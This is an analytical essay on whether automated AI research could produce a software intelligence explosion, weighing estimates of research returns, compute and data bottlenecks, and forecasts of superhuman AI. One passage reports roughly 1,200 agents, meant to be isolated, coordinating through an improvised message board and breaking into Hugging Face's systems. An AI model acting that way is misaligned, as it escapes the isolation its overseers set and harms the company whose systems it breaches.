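Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not provided the evidence it needs. As Harris reports it, the hypothesis holds that AI will take years at most to become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Thorstad's reasons for doubt include scarce inputs, physical limits and the tendency of easy discoveries to come first, which he illustrates with Moore's law.

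Moore's law is weaker evidence than it appears that diminishing returns would stop AI from speeding up its own development. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of researchers came with about five doublings of density (r ≈ 5). Ideas did get harder to find, but if denser chips had done the industry's research, and each doubling of density had doubled the research effort, progress would still have accelerated strongly.

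Thorstad also objects that better hardware may not produce proportionally better thinking. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If research ability behaves the same way, effort grows far more slowly than efficiency, and a high r is no longer enough. The finding may partly depend on the units, though. A chess rating rises by the same amount each time the odds of winning multiply by a given factor, so a linear gain in rating can represent a large gain in playing strength.

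Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI answered Thorstad in the comments below Harris's article, citing work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in which growth accelerates despite strong diminishing returns, because AI can replace most human labour and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, since a strong enough growth assumption can always outweigh them. He counts them among five reasons for scepticism that a good argument for the singularity would have to overcome. He also distinguished accelerated growth, which has moved to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. An economy could grow ten times as fast as today's without its growth rate continuing to rise.

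Another commenter objected that people are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves, so there should be plenty of room above them. He asked what evidence Thorstad would accept short of an actual intelligence explosion. His first point is about how far intelligence can rise, and it leaves open how quickly further improvements get harder to make.

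The case for an explosion assumes that research effort grows roughly in step with efficiency and that r stays above 1 through a long series of improvements. Thorstad needs only the weaker premise that nobody has shown this. To claim that an explosion will not happen, he would need evidence that r is below 1 or that AI research effort lags far behind efficiency, and diminishing returns alone do not establish either.

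### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a type of software improved with how much research went into it. The methodological survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson both examined the history of software and AI algorithms in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite them for the finding that progress would not speed up by itself with a fixed number of human researchers. In the research equation, this means only that beta is above zero, which leaves open whether lambda is larger than beta.

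Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Across three subfields of AI research, the central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r may be below the threshold in two of the three subfields.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these central values, a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, to calculate how quickly fully automated research would accelerate. Each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

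A lambda of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although duplicated work should make the increase less than double. Compute may have grown alongside the number of researchers, so that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from compute. A lower lambda slows the acceleration even when r stays at about 1.4. A tenfold acceleration then takes 17 months if lambda is 1.40, 23 months if it is 1, and 44 months if it is 0.5.

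The calculation also starts from today's pace, although full automation might first cause a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company's computers could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. They get this range by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text that language models process) that OpenAI can generate each day by the number a model uses to do one researcher's daily work. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and there is no historical data on how much a thousandfold increase would achieve. Economists have tested the research equation mainly on growth rates of a few per cent a year.

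Several weaknesses affect r itself:

- Compute budgets grew quickly during the years the data covers. Some improvements pay off only at large scale, so r would probably be lower on fixed hardware.
- The estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends more directly on how cheaply it can run models.
- Most estimates leave out gains from later stages of training and from better tools, which would raise r.
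- More capable systems might achieve things that no number of weaker ones could, which would make the feedback stronger than r suggests.
- Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the different authors who published in a field, and a field's boundaries are partly arbitrary.

Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments. The central estimates point to acceleration under full automation, but the evidence is too weak to rule out the opposite.

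### A threshold for today's laboratories

People still do much of the research, so a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does not yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that covers this situation by multiplying three elasticities:

1. the returns to research, r;
2. the rise in research effort when models become more capable;
3. the rise in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

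Acceleration sustains itself if the three-part product is greater than 1. This condition follows from the same research equation. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly changes the rate of improvement by 1 − β per cent. It also makes models more capable, which adds to research effort, and each 1 per cent of added effort raises the rate of improvement by a further λ per cent. Growth speeds up if the two effects add up to more than 1 per cent. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides of this inequality and dividing by β gives the condition on the product.

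For the first elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in training compute, and assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The second elasticity must therefore be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

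This agrees with the break-even point for full automation. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which is enough to double research effort if each point raises it by 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds a little under 50 per cent to research effort, about half the increase needed.

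Both numbers are uncertain. In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate differ. The table uses the same growth rate for research effort throughout, a tripling each year.

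| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the observed 9 per cent would already exceed the threshold. If research effort has been more than tripling each year, the threshold rises again. Cunningham and colleagues think this may be happening now, because laboratories are using far more compute to run AI systems that write code for their own staff.

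The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey's fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per index point. The fourfold figure also measures only the productivity of people, who are just one input to research. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as in an older estimate the paper cites, a fourfold gain in productivity raises total research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. The 9 per cent calculation also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with another model's index score.

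An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19 per cent a point, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest also estimating the second elasticity from the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older data implies that each index point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. Multiplying this by the spending share gives the effect on total effort. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI systems. Laboratories do not publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with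 spending on people and experiments.

### How r can exceed 1 without self-sustaining acceleration today

Current progress may not sustain itself even if estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 are correct. The r > 1 condition assumes that AI systems do all the research, so effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. Today's feedback from efficiency to research effort is weaker. If research effort grows in proportion to A^s, acceleration sustains itself when r × s is greater than 1, with s equal to 1 under full automation.

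| If r is | s must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 |

The fourfold productivity figure implies that s is about 0.56. If salaries are a third of research costs, s is about 0.19. The laboratories would be past the threshold today only with the larger s and the highest r, and then only barely. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough, though they expect newer systems to be close.

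A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold before AI systems do all its research. Burtsev derives a similar threshold from a separate model and finds that amplification is slow just above it, so the crossing might be hard to notice. Fast progress would not prove that a laboratory had crossed the threshold, because a company can also move quickly by spending more, without strong feedback from AI.

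The industry as a whole may also pass the threshold before any one company does. In an example based on Burtsev's model, an improvement at one of two similar laboratories generates 0.7 times as much further improvement there, and 0.4 times as much at its rival through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 even though neither laboratory would pass it alone. A calibration based on Anthropic's staff leaves this effect out.

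### What the laboratories report

The best available evidence on how fast s is rising comes from inside the companies, although they choose what to measure and publish. The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which includes the survey behind the fourfold figure. In March 2026, 130 research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

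In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. More code helps research only if writing code was holding it back.

In another test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which suits current models unusually well, and the results do not mean that Anthropic's research sped up as much.

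Claude has also done more open-ended work. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

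Models' judgement about what to try next seems to be improving more slowly. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked various models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

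Later figures support the same conclusion. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This share cannot be substituted for s, because the work people still do may be the part that limits progress. According to OpenAI's September 2026 documentation, GPT-6 Astra fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

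Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR that measured diminishing returns to AI research effort more directly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers had already worked to optimise. The agents found some improvements at low cost, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, ran into diminishing returns much later. The agents' results come from a single run. Repeating the experiment with successive models would show whether newer agents can spend more before their progress stalls, and how quickly that limit is rising.

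## Could shortages of compute, data or human work stop the acceleration?

The condition that r must exceed 1 treats research effort as a single quantity, as if a laboratory short of one input could make up for it with another. On fixed hardware, AI agents would add much more thinking but no chips for experiments, and people would still have to do whatever the agents could not. Whether these shortages would stop an acceleration depends on how well the plentiful inputs can replace the scarce ones.

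### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

Suppose a laboratory's research staff grows a hundredfold overnight but its supply of chips stays the same. If careful thought can replace trial runs, for example by predicting which ideas will fail, then researchers and chips are substitutes, and the new researchers speed up progress a great deal. Researchers and chips are complements if nobody can trust an idea until it has had a large trial run, in which case most of the new researchers wait for hardware.

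Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ). When chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses σ per cent more chips per researcher. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the laboratory can only use them in fixed proportions. The usual formula is:

*E = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

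Here E is research effort, K is compute for research and L is the number of researchers. If K and L both start at 1, gamma (γ) is the share of research spending that initially goes to chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table sets γ at one half.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
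| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. A year's progress would then take about 12 days, so progress could still accelerate dramatically even if a shortage of chips limited it. But the speed-up would not last. If lambda and beta are both 1, five doublings of efficiency make further gains 32 times harder to find, which returns the pace to where it started even with unlimited researchers.

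The limit also depends on how scarce chips are at the start. With σ at 0.83, the limit is about 8-fold if chips make up two thirds of research costs and 243-fold if they make up one third.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They estimated each company's headcount, average wage, research compute and the rental price of the chips it was probably using. They then examined how compute per employee changed as staff became more expensive relative to chips.

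Their first specification uses the raw amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, researchers and chips are strong substitutes.

The second specification assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It divides research compute by the compute used for training, which gives the number of full-size experiments a company could run. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

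The same data support both results because wages fell as a share of research spending throughout the period. The first specification uses the price of raw compute, which was falling relative to wages, so the smaller wage share means that companies were replacing people with chips. The second uses the cost of full-size experiments, which was rising relative to wages because models were growing so fast. In that case, the smaller wage share means that companies kept paying for experiments because people could not replace them.

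The two results have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion:

- If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for the fixed supply of chips, and the condition is the familiar one that r must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ). With half of research costs going on chips, r would have to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
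- If σ is below 1, research effort can never rise past a fixed limit. Progress keeps accelerating only if beta is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of full-size experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the second specification. It also puts training compute on both sides of that regression, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence in its favour.

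The first result also depends on which data are used and how the price of compute is calculated. It stays between 2.3 and 2.8 when Whitfill and Wu use only DeepMind's data, leave out 2024, or correct for outside influences on wages. But it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but at 0.89 both specifications rule out a software intelligence explosion.

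Better algorithms would ease the shortage of experiments only if experiments can stay small. Doubling efficiency halves the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. When both inputs grow together, acceleration again requires r to exceed 1. If experiments must instead keep up with the newest model, their number stays the same, because that model's effective compute grows as fast as efficiency improves.

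Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how well small training runs predict the results of large ones. Researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small runs, and more research could improve these predictions. But small runs may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale.

### An experiment that could decide

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive with human labour, they suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

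Doubling the researchers is a weak test, though. In the example with equal cost shares, twice the researchers on the same chips produce 47 per cent more effort if σ is 2.58 and 33 per cent more if it is 0.5. A manager estimating the effect could hardly tell those two figures apart, although an explosion is possible in the first case and practically ruled out in the second. With a hundred times the researchers, effort rises 35-fold in the first case and less than twofold in the second. A company can multiply its AI agents by a hundred but not its staff, so the version of the test with AI labour would be more informative as well as cheaper.

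To choose between Whitfill and Wu's specifications, the experiment would also have to vary the size of the trial runs. Some teams would develop improvements using many small runs and others using a few large ones, with the same total compute. The laboratory would then test all the improvements on a full-size model. If those from small runs worked just as well, raw compute would be the better measure, and AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own to estimate σ.

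### Improvements that depend on scale

Past improvements give some reason to doubt the results of small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model, and most of the efficiency gains they found grow with the size of the training run. They now estimate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold in total between 2012 and 2023, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version of their study. On a logarithmic scale, two changes whose benefits depend on size account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain.

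The larger of the two changes was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 350-fold from the switch. The other change, a better balance between model size and training data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale.

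Small developers gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the period's improvements combined gave less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. For very small runs, the gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

A laboratory whose hardware stopped growing would keep its existing gains and could still look for new ones, but older inventions would stop becoming more valuable each year. New inventions would also be harder to recognise, because an improvement that needs a large run to show its value may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow discovery as well. This supports the second specification, in which experiments have to grow with the models.

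The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. As training runs grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs increases by about 63 per cent a year. They are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so their advantage over transformers does not grow. A laboratory could therefore report rapid progress against an old baseline while gaining nothing over the method it already uses.

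These findings rest on models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. The extrapolation depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have worked at large scale, which few researchers have studied. The work also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Because one invention produced most of the gain, past averages are a poor guide to what a very large number of AI researchers might find, even on fixed hardware.

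### Research as a collection of tasks

Tadepalli examines a shortage of human work. In the standard research equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as many separate, complementary tasks.

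In this model, AI progress increases capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, meaning how much work a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency.

A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers shows why neither can replace the other. Suppose first that AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and that efficiency rises without limit. The automated work soon takes no time at all, and all 1,000 people concentrate on the remaining tenth. If the tasks are perfect complements, research output can rise at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value for substitution between tasks, 0.61, it can rise at most about 370-fold. In general, if L is the number of human researchers, α is the automated share of tasks, and σ now measures how well one task can substitute for another:

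*limit on research effort = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))*

Suppose instead that the laboratory's chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and that efficiency stops improving. Even if AI learns to do every remaining task, the laboratory never has more than the equivalent of 2,000 researchers working. Progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers.

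An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and the limit set by human work to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each condition is similar to the requirement that r exceed 1. The slower-growing of the two quantities determines the long-run pace. Full automation is not necessary, because in the model the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

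Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent data, then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions met | | | 49% |

The efficiency figure comes from comparing growth in efficiency, about 2.5 times a year, with growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4 times. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and estimates how much working time goes to tasks of each length. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli counts only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that comes from better software,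 because hardware is fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

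The central estimate for efficiency is very close to the threshold, so small choices of method can move it to the other side. The estimate would be 1.36 if Tadepalli had used only the falling price of running models, or about 0.1 using only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort, which Tadepalli does only at the upper end of the range, would lower the central estimate to 0.8.

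In this model, chips only run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute used for training and experiments, and Tadepalli says it cannot show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. The simulations therefore test only whether AI labour could replace human labour fast enough if compute for experiments never ran short. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a laboratory could meet both conditions and still stall. The model also underestimates the potential for an explosion in one respect, because it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain.

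### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this limit by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method also suits AI research, because an agent can make a change, run the program and measure the result. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow and costly laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. So a data shortage seems more likely to keep the gains from spreading to other fields than to stop AI from speeding up AI research.

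Training time could become a limit sooner. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with fully automated research, the third doubling of efficiency would take only 2.6 months, so within the first year efficiency would be doubling in less time than one of these runs takes.

Laboratories could keep improving an existing model with further rounds of training, which take less time than training a new one from scratch. They could also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but a laboratory that halves its training time whenever efficiency doubles gets the same capability sooner instead of a more capable model. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

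### Friction inside the laboratory

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because each round of improvement will lose so much to friction. He agrees that AI is already improving AI, and expects it to automate much of the engineering and many routine experiments.

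Lambert's first reason is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a better score does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers combine many ideas and balance many goals. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things.

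Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. A researcher benefits a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the diminishing returns with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90 per cent of a job can be split among workers, a hundred workers finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model has the same limit when tasks are perfect complements.

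The third source of friction is organisational. People decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts that a company would let AI systems run experiments from start to finish on billions of dollars' worth of compute. He thinks this alone would slow progress only slightly.

The second argument is partly about people's ability to manage agents, but agents may not always need people to manage them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that large groups of agents can organise themselves, but not that a thousand agents would discover much more than ten would. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, spending more on agents soon stopped helping.

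A more general reply is that further automation can raise the limit that bottlenecks place on the speedup. Under Amdahl's law, that limit is tenfold if people must do 10 per cent of the work, but rises to a hundredfold if their share falls to 1 per cent. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues (2026), who show that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Tadepalli's capability condition expresses the same idea for software alone. On this view, Lambert would need to show that the human share of the work will shrink slowly, not just that some human work will remain.

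Tadepalli's central estimate suggests that it is shrinking fast, but the evidence comes from tasks unlike the ones Lambert has in mind. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope. They average 3.2 on METR's own 16-point messiness scale, and none scores above 8. The estimate also relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Anthropic has better data, having sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated. But it has published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check whether AI is taking over the messy work as quickly as the rest.

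## How much would higher cost and difficulty delay superhuman AI?

If superhuman AI needs ten times as much effective compute as expected, the delay is the time laboratories take to increase their effective compute tenfold. That is about 0.9 years if physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, because effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. If growth slows to 1.3-fold and 1.5-fold, effective compute grows only 1.95-fold a year and the delay is about 3.4 years.

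Both of the slower rates have some basis. A laboratory whose budget stopped growing would still get about 1.3 times as much compute each year, because hardware would provide more compute per dollar. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale.

### The arithmetic of delay

The delay is the logarithm of the error divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute.

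| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Delay if AI is 10 times harder | Delay if AI is 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.3 times | 3 times | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 years | 10.3 years |
| 1.3 times | 10 times | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |

Once the largest training runs stop using a growing share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total stock of chips, which now grows 3.3-fold a year. This limit hardly changes the delay. A flat budget would delay superhuman AI much more, unless algorithms improved tenfold a year even without growth in spending. Tenfold is the highest published estimate of their recent rate of improvement.

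Higher prices cause delays in the same way. If chips suddenly cost twice as much, a laboratory with the same budget gets half the compute. This sets the laboratory back by three months if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and by a year if it grows 1.95-fold.

### The chance of success in each year

Nobody knows how much effective compute superhuman AI requires. Suppose the requirement is between one and a million times today's level, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely to contain it. At the fast rate, laboratories cover 1.13 steps a year, so they have about a 19 per cent chance of reaching the requirement in any given year. At the slow rate of 0.29 steps a year, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

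If fast growth lasts three more years and then gives way to the slow rate, there is a 57 per cent chance that superhuman AI arrives within those three years. The remaining 43 per cent is spread over the following nine years. Because the slowdown comes after the median date, that date stays 2.7 years away, but the date by which success is 90 per cent likely moves from 4.8 years away to 9.9.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also attributes its long tail of late dates to slower growth in compute and human labour in later years. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave AI a 60 per cent chance of fully taking over coding by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. The probability therefore rises by an average of about 18 percentage points a year until 2030 and 4 a year from then until 2035, close to the figures in the example.

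Superhuman AI therefore seems most likely to arrive while spending is still climbing, but only if the requirement is likely to be met during the boom. If the requirement is between a thousand and a billion times today's level, the chance of meeting it during three years of fast growth is only about 7 per cent, and nearly all the probability falls in the years of slow growth.

The 5 per cent is also the chance estimated from today. If three years passed without success, forecasters would know that the first 3.4 steps had not been enough. They would then put the chance for the following year at 11 per cent, and the yearly chance would keep rising as less of the range remained. On Halstead's figures, if there had been no success by January 2030, the chance of success within the next five years would be 50 per cent.

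The example also assumes that efficiency growth stays at 1.5-fold after the slowdown. If AI systems were doing much of the research by then, efficiency could grow faster as budgets levelled off, and the yearly chance might not fall. Effective compute may also be the wrong measure. If what is missing is an idea that somebody could have at any scale, a halt in spending matters less, although a boom pays for more people and experiments to look for it.

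### How long can compute keep growing?

In the early 2020s CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that compute for the largest models could not keep growing at its recent pace for long, and that the slowdown might already have begun. It cited the expense of training and the limited supply of chips. By its figures, compute had grown 600,000-fold between a leading model of 2012 and one of 2020, or about 5.3-fold a year. Compute kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year until at least 2024, when data became scarce. So predictions that the limit is near deserve some caution.

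For the total computing power of AI chips to grow 3.3-fold a year, while each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, spending must rise about 2.5-fold a year. AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and world output is somewhat more than $100 trillion, so at that rate AI spending would exceed today's world output in about five years. If AI spending instead stopped rising as a share of the economy, and the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, computing power could grow only about 1.34-fold a year, which is close to the slow case in the table.

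Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best arguments against an acceleration, and one of them, Basil Halperin, has a forthcoming paper on it, *Running out of GDP*. The argument fails if AI makes the economy grow fast enough to pay for its own hardware. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, tenfold compute adds about 15 points, so economic output would have to rise tenfold with every 15-point gain to pay for the next tenfold increase in compute. Output has not grown at anything like that rate. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

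A single company can avoid the limit for longer. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI developer's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is almost exactly the break-even rate. Some of that growth had causes other than better models, such as a larger share of compute going to customers. Revenue growth must also slow once the company's revenue is a noticeable share of the economy.

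Investors' caution could slow growth well before the money runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites the disbelief Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors are more likely to fund a thousandfold expansion in tenfold stages, checking the returns after each one. Lengthening each stage from 18 months to three years would cut compute growth from 4.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI expects this kind of slowdown because construction lead times are getting longer.

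Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote. That total is less than a tenth of one year's capital expenditure, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. Cunningham and colleagues also name electricity as a possible limit. Shortages of power and sites would probably have the effect Epoch AI describes, making each stage take longer.

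### What slower compute does to time horizons

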